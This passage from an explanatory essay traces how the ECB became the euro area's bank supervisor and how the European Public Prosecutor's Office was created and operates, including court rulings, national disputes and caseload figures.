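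National supervisors did this work before 2014, and they had reasons to be lenient with their own banks. *On-Site Inspecting Zombie Lending* (Bonfim, Cerqueiro and colleagues, 2022) summarises two economic models of the problem. In one, by Acharya (2003), leniency in one country gives its banks an advantage over foreign competitors, so supervisors elsewhere relax too. In the other, by Steinkamp and colleagues (2021), a national supervisor lets banks report doubtful loans as sound so that they can pledge them to the euro area's central banks for cash. If a bank then fails, all the member countries share the loss.

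Early Europe-wide stress tests relied heavily on national supervisors, and their results gave reason to suspect such leniency. Ireland's two largest banks passed in July 2010, but four months later Ireland asked for a bailout because of the cost of rescuing its banks. The French-Belgian bank Dexia passed in July 2011 but needed a rescue that October.

Banks and governments could also weaken each other. A state that rescued its banks took on debt, and when lenders began to doubt that it could repay, its bonds lost value. Domestic banks held many of those bonds, so they grew weaker and needed more help.

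### The June 2012 bargain

By June 2012 Spain and Italy were paying 6 to 7% to borrow, according to the European Policy Centre's *Post Summit Analysis* (2012). Spain had just asked the EU's rescue funds for up to €100 billion for its banks. The funds would lend the money to the Spanish state, which would pass it on to the banks, so the rescue would add to the state debt that worried lenders.

Spain wanted the funds to put capital (the shareholders' money that absorbs losses) directly into its banks. Agence Europe's *First banking union then budget and economic union* reported that the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, could accept this only with a reliable supervisor in place, and that she trusted the ECB because it was independent. Her condition made sense for a creditor country, because if the funds owned shares in Spanish banks, German taxpayers would bear part of the losses that Spanish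 supervisors had overlooked.

Euro area leaders reached a deal on the night of 28 June. The Council of the European Union's *Euro Area Summit Statement* (2012) asked ministers to consider proposals for a single bank supervisor "as a matter of urgency" by the end of the year. Once that supervisor was effective, the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's permanent rescue fund, "could, following a regular decision, have the possibility to recapitalize banks directly". This committed creditor countries to very little, because all the fund's members had to agree before it could add a new instrument.

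The statement also promised to examine Ireland's case. The Irish government had already borrowed heavily to rescue its banks and hoped the fund would take over some of the cost. The government welcomed the deal but told the Irish parliament a week later that it could not yet estimate the benefit (Oireachtas, 2012).

### What became of the promise

Technical talks on direct recapitalisation were due to start in September 2012, according to the Eurogroup (2012), the group of euro area finance ministers. That month the German, Dutch and Finnish finance ministers declared that losses from before the new supervision began should remain a national responsibility, which would have excluded most of what Spain and Ireland wanted covered.

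Spain's government eventually borrowed about €41 billion for its banks, which the June deal had been meant to avoid. The ESM created its direct recapitalisation instrument in December 2014, a month after the ECB took over supervision. It capped the instrument at €60 billion and required a bank's shareholders and creditors to take losses first. No bank ever received money from it, and Ireland got no refund.

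In December 2018 euro area leaders decided to replace the instrument with a credit line from the ESM to the Single Resolution Fund, which banks pay into and which helps wind up failing banks. This required amending the ESM treaty, and in December 2023 Italy's parliament voted against ratifying the amendment.

The ECB therefore became the supervisor, but the debtor countries received little of what they had been promised in return. They had no good way to enforce the bargain, because ECB supervision was hard to reverse and keeping the promise still required Germany's consent. They did benefit from the ECB's pledge in the summer of 2012 to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, and from its announcement in September that it could buy the bonds of countries in trouble. Borrowing costs fell sharply, which also reduced the pressure on creditors to honour the June promise.

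### A vote that needed every government

The leaders chose Article 127(6) as the legal basis to avoid a treaty change, since it already allowed the Council to give the ECB "specific tasks" in bank supervision. But the article required a unanimous vote of all EU members, including those outside the euro whose banks the ECB would not supervise.

The United Kingdom, which did not intend to join, used this to protect itself. It feared that the euro countries would vote as a bloc in the European Banking Authority, the EU agency that drafts common technical rules for banks. The other governments agreed that important decisions there would need separate majorities among participating and non-participating states. Finance ministers unanimously agreed on the supervisor on 13 December 2012, and the Council of the European Union adopted Regulation 1024/2013 in October 2013.

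Germany was reluctant for a different reason. It wanted outside supervision of other countries' large banks, but it also had more than 400 savings banks, most of them small and tied to towns and districts. They lent locally and guaranteed one another's survival. The Commission's September 2012 proposal would have put all of the euro area's roughly 6,000 banks under ECB supervision. France wanted every bank included, but Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, warned that the German parliament was unlikely to accept that.

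The difference partly reflected the two countries' banking systems. Three large banks dominate the French sector, while small regional banks hold a significant share of Germany's (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, *Supranational Supervision*, 2022). A size threshold would leave much more of the German system under national supervision.

Ministers settled on a threshold. The ECB directly supervises a bank if any of the following applies:

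- its assets exceed €30 billion
- its assets exceed 20% of its country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion
- it is one of the three most significant banks in its country
- it has asked for or received direct help from the euro area's rescue funds

The ECB can also directly supervise a bank that is important to its national economy or has large cross-border business. At the start, it directly supervised about 130 banks, which held roughly 85% of the euro area's banking assets.

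The threshold kept the ECB's workload manageable, but a bank's size is an imperfect guide to the risk it poses. Spain's crisis had come largely from regional savings banks, and according to the regulation's preamble, smaller banks can threaten financial stability. The regulation therefore lets the ECB inspect any smaller bank and, if necessary, take over its supervision. German supervisors continued to supervise Germany's savings banks by default, but Germany cannot veto an ECB decision to intervene.

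L-Bank, the development bank of the German state of Baden-Württemberg, soon challenged its supervision by the ECB. It had more than €30 billion in assets but argued that it was a low-risk bank that German supervisors could handle. The Court of Justice rejected its final appeal in May 2019, ruling that the ECB has exclusive competence for the tasks in the regulation and that national authorities help it carry them out. In July 2019 Germany's Constitutional Court also upheld the regulation, but read it more narrowly, holding that national authorities had kept supervisory powers of their own. An EU law that took effect that June had already taken L-Bank out of ECB supervision by removing it and several other German development banks from the banking rules altogether.

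### How the ECB inspects a bank

The ECB gets most of its information without visiting banks. Under Article 10 of the regulation, it can require a bank, its holding company, its staff and any contractor that runs part of its business to supply information, including at regular intervals. They cannot refuse on grounds of professional secrecy. Article 11 lets the ECB examine and copy books and records and demand explanations from staff. It can interview outsiders only if they consent.

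Article 12 covers visits to business premises but not private homes. The ECB normally gives the bank at least five working days' notice, and tells the national supervisor at least a week before it notifies the bank. If a warning would undermine the inspection, the ECB can arrive unannounced, though it must still tell the national supervisor beforehand.

National officials must assist the ECB's inspectors. They have the same powers as the inspectors and work under ECB coordination. If the bank resists, the national supervisor must help in accordance with national law, including by sealing rooms and records. If the supervisor lacks the power to seal them, it must ask other national authorities for help.

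Article 13 keeps the Hoechst division of labour, so a national judge can check whether the planned force is excessive but not whether the inspection is necessary. It also lets the judge ask why the ECB suspects an infringement, as in a cartel case. This fits bank supervision awkwardly, because Article 12 requires only that an inspection be necessary for the ECB's tasks. Many visits are routine, or in Roemer's terms checks without suspicion, so a visit from the ECB need not alarm a bank's lenders the way a special visit from Eurostat can alarm a government's.

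Banks also have little to gain from obstructing the ECB. Obstruction breaches an ECB decision and can bring a fine of up to 10% of yearly turnover, compared with up to 1% for obstructing a competition inspection. The bank will also need the ECB's approval for years afterwards, for instance to buy a competitor or appoint a new chief executive.

A joint supervisory team oversees each large bank from day to day. Its coordinator comes from the ECB and may not be a national of the bank's home country, while the sub-coordinators and many of the staff come from national supervisors. The ECB appoints separate teams for on-site inspections under Article 143 of its framework regulation (reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 143 ECB decision to conduct an on-site inspection under Article 12*, 2014). National supervisors supply most of the inspectors.

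In a typical inspection of a loan portfolio, the inspectors request data from the bank and use it to pick a sample of loans. They read the files, question the staff who made the loans, and check whether the bank has set aside enough money for losses. The bank can comment on a draft report. After the final report, the joint supervisory team tells the bank what to fix and by when.

The ECB normally starts between 100 and 200 on-site inspections a year and separately examines dozens of the models that banks use to calculate risk. It now directly supervises a little over 110 banks, so the average bank can expect an inspection about once a year.

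A Latvian case shows how the ECB's power over smaller banks can help a national supervisor. PNB Banka was below the threshold for direct ECB supervision and had breached limits on lending to a single client since 2016. Its owners complained that the Latvian supervisor was treating them unfairly, started arbitration against Latvia, and asked the ECB to intervene. The ECB replied that it did not consider the supervisor's measures excessive.

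In September 2018 the arbitration tribunal recommended that Latvia not withdraw PNB Banka's licence over one of the disputed requirements. The Latvian supervisor believed this left it unable to act, and on 21 December it asked the ECB to take over. According to the General Court's *PNB Banka v ECB* (2022), the ECB's Supervisory Board, where national supervisors sit with ECB representatives, approved a draft inspection decision on 10 January 2019. The draft became final on 21 January because the Governing Council, the ECB's highest decision-making body, raised no objection. The bank learned of the inspection on 14 February and sued. In August 2019 the ECB declared that the bank was failing, and in 2022 the bank lost its case.

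Consumer protection and the fight against money laundering remained national tasks rather than passing to the ECB. The latter mattered in Latvia, where several banks did much of their business with clients in Russia and other former Soviet states. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority is due to start supervising some of the riskiest institutions directly in 2028.

### The 2014 review of 130 banks

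Before taking over supervision, the ECB reviewed 130 banks over about ten months to find out what losses it would inherit from the national supervisors. The ECB's *Transcript of the comprehensive assessment press conference* (2014) describes the review's two parts.

The first part checked whether the banks' existing loans were worth what their accounts claimed. Reviewers went through the files of about 119,000 borrowers from more than 800 loan portfolios, picking the riskiest. They projected the errors they found onto similar loans whose files they had not read. They also tested the banks' statistical methods for small loans and revalued the property and other assets securing loans, cutting the value of those assets by about 10%.

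The second part was a stress test of whether each bank would still have capital worth at least 5.5% of its risk-weighted assets after three years of severe recession.

The reviewers cut the banks' asset values by €48 billion. They also raised the banks' total non-performing loans (those that borrowers are unlikely to repay in full) by €136 billion, or 18%. Applying one definition to every bank added €55 billion of this, because the banks' own definitions were generally looser. The file review and its projections added the other €81 billion.

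Twenty-five banks fell short of the required capital by a total of €25 billion. Nine were Italian, three Greek, three Cypriot and only one German, according to Mondaq's *ECB comprehensive assessment results announced* (2014). Twelve had already raised enough money during 2014, which left 13 banks with a gap of slightly over €9 billion.

The final gap was small partly because banks had prepared. Between July 2013 and the announcement of the results, they strengthened their balance sheets by more than €200 billion, including €60 billion in new shares. Some would have done this anyway as markets recovered, but the prospect of an outside inspection probably did more to strengthen balance sheets than the findings did.

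Journalists questioned how severe the test was, since it left out deflation. Vítor Constâncio, the ECB's vice-president, replied that the ECB did not expect deflation. Euro area prices were lower in December 2014 than a year earlier, though the fall was small and brief. Spain's Banco Popular passed the review but failed in June 2017, which is a bigger problem for the review's credibility.

### Whether banks behaved differently

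The best evidence on the effects of ECB supervision comes from Germany, where banks on both sides of the threshold often lend to the same company. Haselmann and colleagues used the German central bank's loan register for 2008 to 2017 to study 43 banks that calculate their own risk weights, the percentages that determine how much capital a bank needs for each loan. A €100 million loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50 million, so a bank that must hold capital worth 10.5% of that amount needs €5.25 million.

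Twenty-nine of the banks moved to the ECB and 14 stayed with German supervisors. When two banks lend to the same company, a change in the gap between their risk weights should reflect their supervisors and not the borrower's health. After the move, the risk weights of ECB-supervised banks rose by about 7 percentage points relative to those of the other banks for the same borrower. Losses on the loans did not change, so the ECB was requiring more capital for the same risk.

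The figures from before the move suggest that this happened because German supervisors had been too soft on large banks, rather than because the ECB was too strict. Under national supervision, the larger banks had reported risk weights about 8 points lower than smaller banks did for the same companies, although the larger banks' loss rates were 0.6 points higher. After the move, the gap in risk weights disappeared.

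The German supervisors had not been more lenient with banks that had heavy losses, as they might have been if they were trying to protect the local economy. The study therefore attributes the leniency to closeness between supervisors and large banks, which can offer supervisors jobs and spend more on lobbying. This is an inference, since the data cannot show supervisors' motives.

Among banks of similar size, those with more foreign supervisors on their supervisory teams also reported higher risk weights. The ECB was badly short of staff at first and left the teams for smaller banks mostly to national officials. When the researchers excluded the smaller banks, the main effect grew to 8.4 points.

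The foreign supervisors seem to have treated banks more equally but known less about them. The risk models of banks that stayed under national supervision became better at predicting which borrowers would default, while those of the larger ECB-supervised banks became slightly worse, mainly for safer loans.

ECB-supervised banks also cut lending to the same company by about 10% relative to other banks, and riskier borrowers moved to banks under national supervision. Companies that had relied on ECB-supervised banks later had lower sales and employment. Tighter inspection of banks above a size threshold therefore moved some of the risk to smaller banks, where supervision was looser.

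The ECB took over the larger banks, which might have changed anyway. But the researchers found a similar effect when they looked only at banks with less than €50 billion in assets, and none when they tested a false threshold of €15 billion. They also found similar average effects in less detailed data for the rest of the euro area. The effect of the 2014 review is harder to separate from that of ECB supervision, because the review covered the same large banks just before the ECB took over. The effect remained when the researchers left out the months between the announcement and the start of supervision.

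Cuadros-Solas, Salvador and Suárez (2023) found that governments' credit ratings were better after the ECB took over supervision of the largest banks. The leaders of 2012 had hoped for this result, but the ECB's promise to support government bonds dates from the same period, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from supervision.

None of this isolates the effect of sending inspectors into a bank. Bonfim and colleagues come closer, using two rounds of inspections in Portugal in 2012 and 2013, before the ECB became a supervisor. Portugal was under a bailout programme, and its central bank inspected the eight largest banking groups with the involvement of the international lenders. Bonfim and colleagues tested whether the banks then stopped refinancing "zombie" companies, which cannot survive without new loans. Banks keep lending to such companies because a default would force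 them to admit a loss.

The first round covered construction, property and closely linked businesses. The second covered all sectors, though the study excluded construction and property companies from its analysis of that round. Fifty-eight central bank employees and 289 outside auditors spent 153,000 hours on loan files, and could talk to the borrowers. The study compared inspected and uninspected banks lending to the same company, and zombie and healthy companies borrowing from the same bank.

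After an inspection, a bank was about four percentage points less likely to refinance a zombie firm, a drop of a fifth. Zombie firms became one to two percentage points more likely to default within a year. But after the first round, banks changed their behaviour only in the sectors the inspectors had examined. The inspections worked by making banks recognise particular losses rather than by deterring bad lending in general.

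If that holds more widely, inspectors have to look at everything they want to change. The Portuguese evidence comes from one country in a deep crisis, where banks had unusually many bad loans to find. The two rounds may have cost around €10 million, excluding the banks' own time. That is small next to the €92 billion in loans the rounds covered.

### Slovenia seizes the ECB's documents

The ECB works through national central banks, so many of its documents are in those banks' offices, where national police can reach them. On 6 July 2016 Slovenian police searched the country's central bank while investigating whether its governor and others had abused their powers when they restructured a Slovenian bank in 2013. The police took all the governor's emails, the electronic documents from 2012 to 2014 on his computers, and papers from his office.

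The ECB protested the same day because EU law makes the Union's archives "inviolable". It proposed a way to separate out its own documents before anyone read them, but the prosecutor called this interference in his investigation. The ECB then lost in one Slovenian court after another. In April 2018 the Constitutional Court dismissed its complaint, ruling that the ECB could not claim the procedural rights it relied on. No Slovenian court asked the Court of Justice what the rule on archives meant, although the ECB had urged the Constitutional Court to do so.

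The Commission brought infringement proceedings against Slovenia and won on 17 December 2020. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-316/19 Commission v Slovenia* (2020) explains that documents connected with the ECB's tasks belong to its archives even when a national central bank holds them. The Commission could not name any protected document among those seized, but the Court still found a breach, reasoning that so many documents seized from a governor who sat on the ECB's Governing Council must have included some. It also held that Slovenia had breached its duty of sincere cooperation by not letting the ECB identify its documents and not returning them.

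Under the ruling, national police may still seize documents at a central bank if they do not belong to the EU's archives. For documents that do, the police must ask the ECB to waive protection and, if it refuses, can go to the EU courts for an order. The ECB had said it would not refuse if disclosure served the proceedings and did not harm its own protected interests.

But the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against Slovenia too late to prevent the harm. The dates in its judgment, *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (2020), show that the police had finished examining the documents by June 2018, two and a half years before the ruling. An international inspectorate that keeps files with national partners would face the same risk, and would probably have no court that could rule against the state.

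### Latvia suspends its central bank governor

On 17 February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the central bank, on suspicion of taking bribes. Two days later it released him but barred him from carrying out his duties. As governor, he also sat on the ECB's Governing Council. If a government could suspend a governor on an accusation alone, it could use that power to influence the ECB's decisions. The ECB's statute therefore lets a dismissed governor, or the ECB itself, challenge the dismissal in the Court of Justice.

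Both the governor and the ECB challenged the ban. In February 2019 the Court ruled that even a temporary ban counts as removal from office, and that it can annul such a decision itself, although normally only national courts can annul national measures. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (2019), Latvia supplied no evidence of bribery in its written case. The Court's president asked for supporting documents at the hearing, but the documents Latvia then sent contained no evidence either, and the Court annulled the ban.

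The Court's ruling allowed Rimšēvičs to return to work the same day. But BloombergQuint's *ECB wins final round in fight over Latvia's curbs on Rimsevics* reported that he still lacked a security clearance, could not see certain central bank documents and remained under travel restrictions.

The criminal case continued, and in 2021 the Court of Justice ruled that governors' immunity under EU law covers only acts in their official capacity for the ECB, which do not include bribery. A Latvian court sentenced Rimšēvičs to six years in prison in December 2023, and an appeal court upheld the verdict on 1 September 2026, according to Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026). He denies the charges.

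The conviction does not make the 2019 ruling wrong, since the Court had asked only whether Latvia had shown enough evidence to suspend him. But the ECB had spent a year defending the position of a man whom Latvian courts later found guilty. Prosecutors accused him of taking bribes to advise a Latvian bank on avoiding the national supervisor's scrutiny and to stay away from meetings about the bank. This is a much cruder form of the closeness that Haselmann and colleagues inferred from German loan data.

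### Who joined by choice

ECB supervision is compulsory for euro countries, and they cannot leave it. Other EU states can join through "close cooperation", in which the ECB instructs the national supervisor, which then gives the orders to the banks. The state has to pass a law obliging its supervisor to obey. It can ask to leave after three years, or immediately if it objects to a particular draft decision. The ECB can suspend or end the arrangement if the state does not comply within 15 days of a warning.

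Only Bulgaria and Croatia used this route, both from October 2020. They wanted to adopt the euro, which requires a currency to first spend at least two years in an exchange-rate system, and the euro countries had made close cooperation a condition for entering that system. The ECB reviewed their main banks before they joined and found two Bulgarian banks short of capital. Croatia adopted the euro in 2023 and Bulgaria in January 2026, so the ECB now supervises their banks on the same terms as those of other euro countries.

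The Czech Republic, Denmark, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Sweden remain outside ECB banking supervision. One drawback of joining is that countries without the euro have no seat on the Governing Council, which has the final say on supervisory decisions. The regulation's safeguards soften this, but a government that used them would probably have to leave. Denmark and Sweden studied membership and put off a decision.

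A bank can still choose ECB supervision for itself by moving to a country that takes part. In October 2018 Nordea, the largest bank in the Nordic countries, moved its headquarters from Stockholm to Helsinki, partly to compete on the same terms as other large European banks. Finland uses the euro, so the move brought Nordea under ECB supervision, while Sweden stayed outside the system.

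## 1997 to 2026: the European Public Prosecutor's Office

Until 2021, only national prosecutors could bring criminal cases against people who stole EU money. The European Public Prosecutor's Office (EPPO) began to take over these cases on 1 June 2021, 24 years after a group of lawyers first proposed such an office.

### From a model code to Article 86

In 1997 a group of criminal lawyers led by Mireille Delmas-Marty, a French professor, finished *Corpus Juris*, a study for the Commission. Its model code of 35 articles defined eight offences against the EU's finances and proposed a European prosecutor to pursue them. The prosecutor would direct deputies in the member states, and the whole EU would count as one territory for their investigations. National courts would hold the trials, with professional judges and no jury. Many British politicians and newspapers treated the code as an attack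 on trial by jury.

In 2000 the Commission asked governments to add a European prosecutor to the treaties, and they declined. The EU constitution they signed in 2004 included one, but French and Dutch voters rejected it the next year. The idea survived as Article 86 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in force since December 2009.

Article 86 allows the Council to create a prosecutor for crimes against the EU's financial interests, by unanimous vote and with the European Parliament's consent. A government that opposes the plan can stay out, but it cannot stop the others. If the Council is not unanimous, nine or more governments can send the draft to the heads of government. If the heads of government cannot agree either, nine or more governments can go ahead by notifying the EU institutions, without the Council vote that enhanced cooperation normally requires. The vote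 on ECB supervision had no such procedure, which is how the United Kingdom won its concessions.

### The national parliaments' objection

The Commission published its proposal on 17 July 2013. National parliaments then had eight weeks to object that it breached subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. Each parliament has two votes, and the Commission must review a criminal justice proposal if objections reach a quarter of all votes. Fourteen chambers from eleven countries objected, casting 18 of the 56 votes, four more than needed.

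Some parliamentary chambers thought that national prosecutors could cope with help from OLAF and from Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates them. The French Senate, by contrast, wanted a European prosecutor organised as a college with members from the member states.

The objection is called a "yellow card" because it does not oblige the Commission to withdraw the proposal. The Commission had withdrawn the only earlier proposal to receive one, on the right to strike, but on 27 November 2013 it decided to keep this one unchanged. It replied that national prosecution of EU fraud was too uneven and that no single state could fix this.

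The parliaments' votes were only a rough guide to what their countries did later. Of the eleven countries, Cyprus, Czechia, France, Romania and Slovenia joined the EPPO at the start, while Hungary, Ireland, Malta, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom did not.

### What the governments changed

The Commission could ignore the parliaments but not the governments, which rewrote the proposal over the next three years. They wanted the EPPO's central office in Luxembourg to have less power. According to a Council paper reproduced in EU Monitor's *Proposal for a Regulation*, the points that caused the most discussion included the duty of states to report crimes to the EPPO, its power to order a delegated prosecutor to open an investigation, and its right to take over a national case.

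| | Commission's proposal, 2013 | Regulation adopted in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | One European Public Prosecutor with four deputies | A chief prosecutor and a college with one European Prosecutor from each participating state |
| Who decides whether a case goes to trial | The European Public Prosecutor | A chamber of three prosecutors, joined by the one supervising the case |
| Competence over fraud against the EU budget | Exclusive | Shared with national prosecutors, with a right to take over their cases |
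| Delegated prosecutors | At least one per state, whom the European Public Prosecutor would pick from a list of at least three | At least two per state, whom the college appoints from the state's nominees |
| Searches in another state | The EU counts as a single legal area | The prosecutor assigns the search to a colleague in that state |

The preamble in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017) describes this as a system of "shared competence", with an impact on national legal orders that is "the least intrusive possible". The system is weaker than the Commission's design in most respects, though exclusive competence would have burdened the new office with every small subsidy fraud in the EU.

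The college sets general policy but may not decide individual cases, which are left to chambers. Each European Prosecutor supervises the cases from his or her own country, whereas the coordinators of the ECB's supervisory teams do not oversee banks from theirs. Governments had a practical reason for the difference, because a supervisor from Portugal would struggle to direct a case under Finnish criminal procedure. But it means that the person in Luxembourg who knows a case best was usually nominated by the government whose officials may be under investigation.

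Alexandros Kazimirov, a fellow at the American Antitrust Institute, argues that this leaves prosecutors open to national influence and that nominations should be centralised. The first appointments gave his concern some support. In July 2020 the Council passed over the candidates whom an independent panel had ranked first for Belgium, Bulgaria and Portugal. The Portuguese government had sent the Council a letter with false statements about its preferred candidate's record. The panel can block unqualified candidates, but its ranking does not bind the Council.

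No single government can block the appointment of the chief prosecutor, however, because the Parliament and the Council make it jointly and the Council needs only a simple majority. Romania had dismissed Laura Codruța Kövesi as head of its anti-corruption prosecution service in 2018, and its government campaigned against her when she applied to lead the EPPO, but she was appointed in October 2019. Andrés Ritter, a German prosecutor, succeeded her on 1 November 2026.

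Even the weaker design did not win unanimous support. The Council of the European Union recorded the deadlock in February 2017, the heads of government failed to agree on 9 March, and on 3 April sixteen states gave notice that they would go ahead without the others. Four more had joined them by 12 October 2017, when the Council adopted the regulation. The Netherlands and Malta followed in 2018, the Netherlands after a new coalition had overcome the Dutch parliament's opposition.

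### How a case runs

Suppose a builder in Slovakia collects €2 million of EU road money for work he never did. If the Slovak police open a criminal case, the Slovak authorities must inform the EPPO without undue delay. The EPPO then has five days to decide whether to take the case, and the chief prosecutor can add five more. In the meantime the Slovak authorities may not do anything that would prevent this, such as closing the case, but they must take urgent steps like securing documents. If the EPPO takes over the case, using its "right of evocation", they must hand over the file and stop investigating.

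The EPPO normally leaves cases with losses below €10,000 to national prosecutors, and it can pursue VAT fraud only if the fraud involves two or more member states and at least €10 million. In some other cases, including corruption, it needs the national authorities' consent to act if another victim probably lost more than the EU did.

A delegated prosecutor in Slovakia runs an EPPO investigation with the same powers as a Slovak prosecutor, and may also keep some national cases. Instructions come from Luxembourg, where the case is randomly assigned to one of the chambers. The Slovak government may not discipline the prosecutor over EPPO work without the European Chief Prosecutor's consent. It may do so for unrelated reasons if it tells the Chief Prosecutor first.

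When the delegated prosecutor wants to search the builder's office, Slovak procedure applies, including any requirement for a judge's approval. The prosecutor must have reasonable grounds to expect useful evidence and no less intrusive way to get it, much as Roemer argued in 1960 about steel inspections. The prosecutor can then instruct the police to carry out the search.

At the end of an investigation, the delegated prosecutor sends the chamber a draft decision. If the draft proposes a trial, the chamber has 21 days to respond, and silence counts as approval. The chamber cannot drop a case that the delegated prosecutor wants to bring to court. This rule favours prosecution, but it also lets the prosecutor closest to the evidence overrule colleagues in Luxembourg who would rather drop a politically awkward case.

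The trial takes place in a national court, usually in the delegated prosecutor's country. The court may not reject evidence merely because it comes from another member state, but it decides how much weight to give it. National courts also review most of the EPPO's procedural steps, so the builder can challenge the search in the same courts as any other suspect.

Kazimirov thinks this structure divides the work badly. The European Prosecutors in Luxembourg do not appear in national courts, and a French delegated prosecutor cannot join an Italian colleague in an Italian courtroom even when both work on the same fraud. He suggests national courts could admit visiting prosecutors for a single case, though he concedes that civil-law countries rarely do this and that language would remain an obstacle.

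### Searches in another country

About 27% of the EPPO's investigations have a cross-border dimension. Under the regulation, a "handling" prosecutor runs the case and an "assisting" prosecutor carries out measures in another country. If that country requires a judge's authorisation for a search, the assisting prosecutor must obtain it there. The regulation does not specify whether the judge may review the justification for the search or only how it is carried out.

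The question reached the Court of Justice through a German case about American biodiesel. A delegated prosecutor in Munich suspected that importers had used false customs declarations to evade about €1.3 million in duties. In late 2021 the prosecutor assigned searches of homes and offices in Austria to an Austrian colleague, who obtained approval from Austrian courts. The suspects complained to the Higher Regional Court in Vienna that the suspicion against them was too weak and the searches disproportionate. In April 2022 the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether it could examine these complaints, given that the investigation was based in Germany.

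If a court where the search takes place could review the justification, it would need the German file, possibly in translation, and judges in each country involved might reach different conclusions about the same suspicion. The Court of Justice of the EU had faced this problem in Hoechst, and it gave a similar answer on 21 December 2023. Under its *Arrêt de la Cour dans l’affaire C-281/22* (2023), courts in the handling prosecutor's country check whether a measure is justified, while courts where the search takes place may review only how the authorities carry it out.

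The Court held that for serious intrusions, such as searching a home or freezing assets, a judge in the handling prosecutor's country must review the justification beforehand. Its adviser, Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, had instead argued that the local court should accept the handling prosecutor's assessment whether or not a judge had approved it (European Law Blog, 2024).

The EPPO (2023) welcomed the ruling as confirmation of its approach to faster cross-border investigations. Critics doubted that it fitted the regulation's text, which requires handling prosecutors to obtain judicial authorisation in their own country only if the assisting prosecutor's country does not require it. After the ruling, searching a house may need a judge's authorisation in both countries. *Yes Indeed, Efficiency Prevails*, a commentary on the judgment, describes the interpretation as difficult to reconcile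 with the wording and largely inspired by the regulation's objectives.

Suspects bear much of the burden. A company in Vienna that thinks a search had no basis must now argue that in a German court, under German law and usually through a German lawyer. But if local courts could review the grounds for a search, a fraudster could gain time by keeping documents in whichever country had the most sceptical judges.

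### Slovenia, Croatia and Greece

Slovenia resisted by not supplying prosecutors. In December 2020 its council of prosecutors selected Matej Oštir and Tanja Frank Eler as delegated prosecutors, but Janez Janša's government did not forward their names. On 27 May 2021, five days before the EPPO opened, the government cancelled the selection, and the justice minister resigned over it. The government argued that the procedure had produced too few candidates for a real choice. Kövesi accused Slovenia of failing in its duty of sincere cooperation.

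The EPPO could do little else, because the regulation sets no deadline for nominating delegated prosecutors. An infringement case would have taken longer than the dispute, which ended in November 2021. The government sent the two names on a provisional basis that month, and the college appointed them. In September 2026 the Council made Frank Eler the European Prosecutor for Slovenia, according to The Brussels Times' *EU appoints two new European prosecutors as reshuffle tackles €67b fraud* (2026).

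Croatia's dispute was about a single case. On 15 November 2024 police arrested the health minister, Vili Beroš, in a corruption investigation into hospitals' purchases of surgical microscopes. Both the EPPO and USKOK, Croatia's anti-corruption prosecutors, were investigating him. The EPPO said that USKOK had not told it about the parallel case, and each claimed the right to continue. Croatia's chief state attorney, Ivan Turudić, decided in favour of USKOK, which is part of the service he heads.

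The government argued that the law provides for this, and the text supports that reading. If the EPPO and national prosecutors disagree over certain limits on the EPPO's competence, the regulation leaves the decision to a national authority that each state designates. Croatia had designated its chief state attorney.

The EPPO answered that the regulation also gives the Court of Justice the final say on such conflicts. Only a court can refer a question to the Court of Justice, so if the designated authority is a prosecutor, the question may never reach it. Kövesi also complained that Turudić had relied on USKOK's account without asking the EPPO for its own, and she reported the matter to the Commission as a threat to the rule of law. The EPPO had made a similar objection in 2022, when Spain's prosecutor general decided a dispute over a Madrid face-mask contract in favour of Spanish prosecutors.

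The EPPO has the better argument. Governments could reasonably insist that a national body draw the boundary, but not that the head of one of the two rival services draw it without appeal. Each state can solve the problem by designating a court to decide.

In Greece the obstacle is Article 86 of the constitution, which lets only parliament prosecute current or former ministers for what they did in office. A prosecutor who finds evidence against a minister must send it to parliament and stop investigating that minister.

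The EPPO ran into this rule after a train crash at Tempi killed 57 people in February 2023. It charged 23 people over a long-delayed, EU-funded railway signalling contract, but it could only refer its information on two former transport ministers to parliament, which initially declined to open a criminal inquiry. In June 2025 the EPPO sent parliament a file on farm subsidy fraud concerning two former agriculture ministers, who both deny wrongdoing. The governing majority chose a general committee of inquiry instead of one that could lead to charges.

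Kövesi argued that the Greek rule conflicts with the regulation. The chief prosecutor can ask a parliament to lift ordinary immunity, and an investigation can support that request, but the Greek rule allows hardly any investigation. Defenders of the rule reply that elected ministers need protection from politically motivated prosecutors, and that the regulation itself tells the EPPO to follow national procedures on immunity. This defence is less persuasive because the minister's own party usually holds the majority that decides on a case. Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis has said that he wants to revise the article, but an amendment needs the approval of two successive parliaments.

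### The caseload

None of these disputes stopped the EPPO from working in the country concerned. At the end of 2025 it had 175 active cases in Greece, 99 in Croatia and 53 in Slovenia, according to the EPPO's *2025 Annual Report*. Slovenia's figure is close to those of Latvia (55) and Lithuania (58), so its late start has had no obvious effect on its caseload. Resistance has mostly protected particular people, who in Croatia and Greece were ministers.

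Across all participating states, the EPPO had 3,602 active investigations, 35% more than a year earlier. It estimated the damage at €67.27 billion, up from €24.8 billion the previous year. In 2025 it brought 275 indictments against 1,438 people, and its conviction rate was close to 95%, according to the EPPO's *Customs and VAT fraud are reshaping the criminal ecosystem in the EU* (2026).

The €67 billion is the prosecutors' own estimate and includes losses to national budgets. Two thirds of it comes from 981 cases of VAT and customs fraud, and 43% comes from Italy. Courts approved the freezing of €1.13 billion in assets during the year, but the EPPO found and froze only €289 million. The conviction rate covers only the minority of cases that have reached a verdict, and prosecutors tend to take their clearest cases to court first.

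The number of cases in a country depends on how hard its authorities look for fraud as well as how much fraud there is. Italy had 991 cases and France 121, though France is a large recipient of farm subsidies. Of the 6,966 crime reports that the EPPO handled in 2025, 4,629 came from private parties and 2,107 from national authorities. Only 143 came from the EU's own institutions and agencies, including OLAF.

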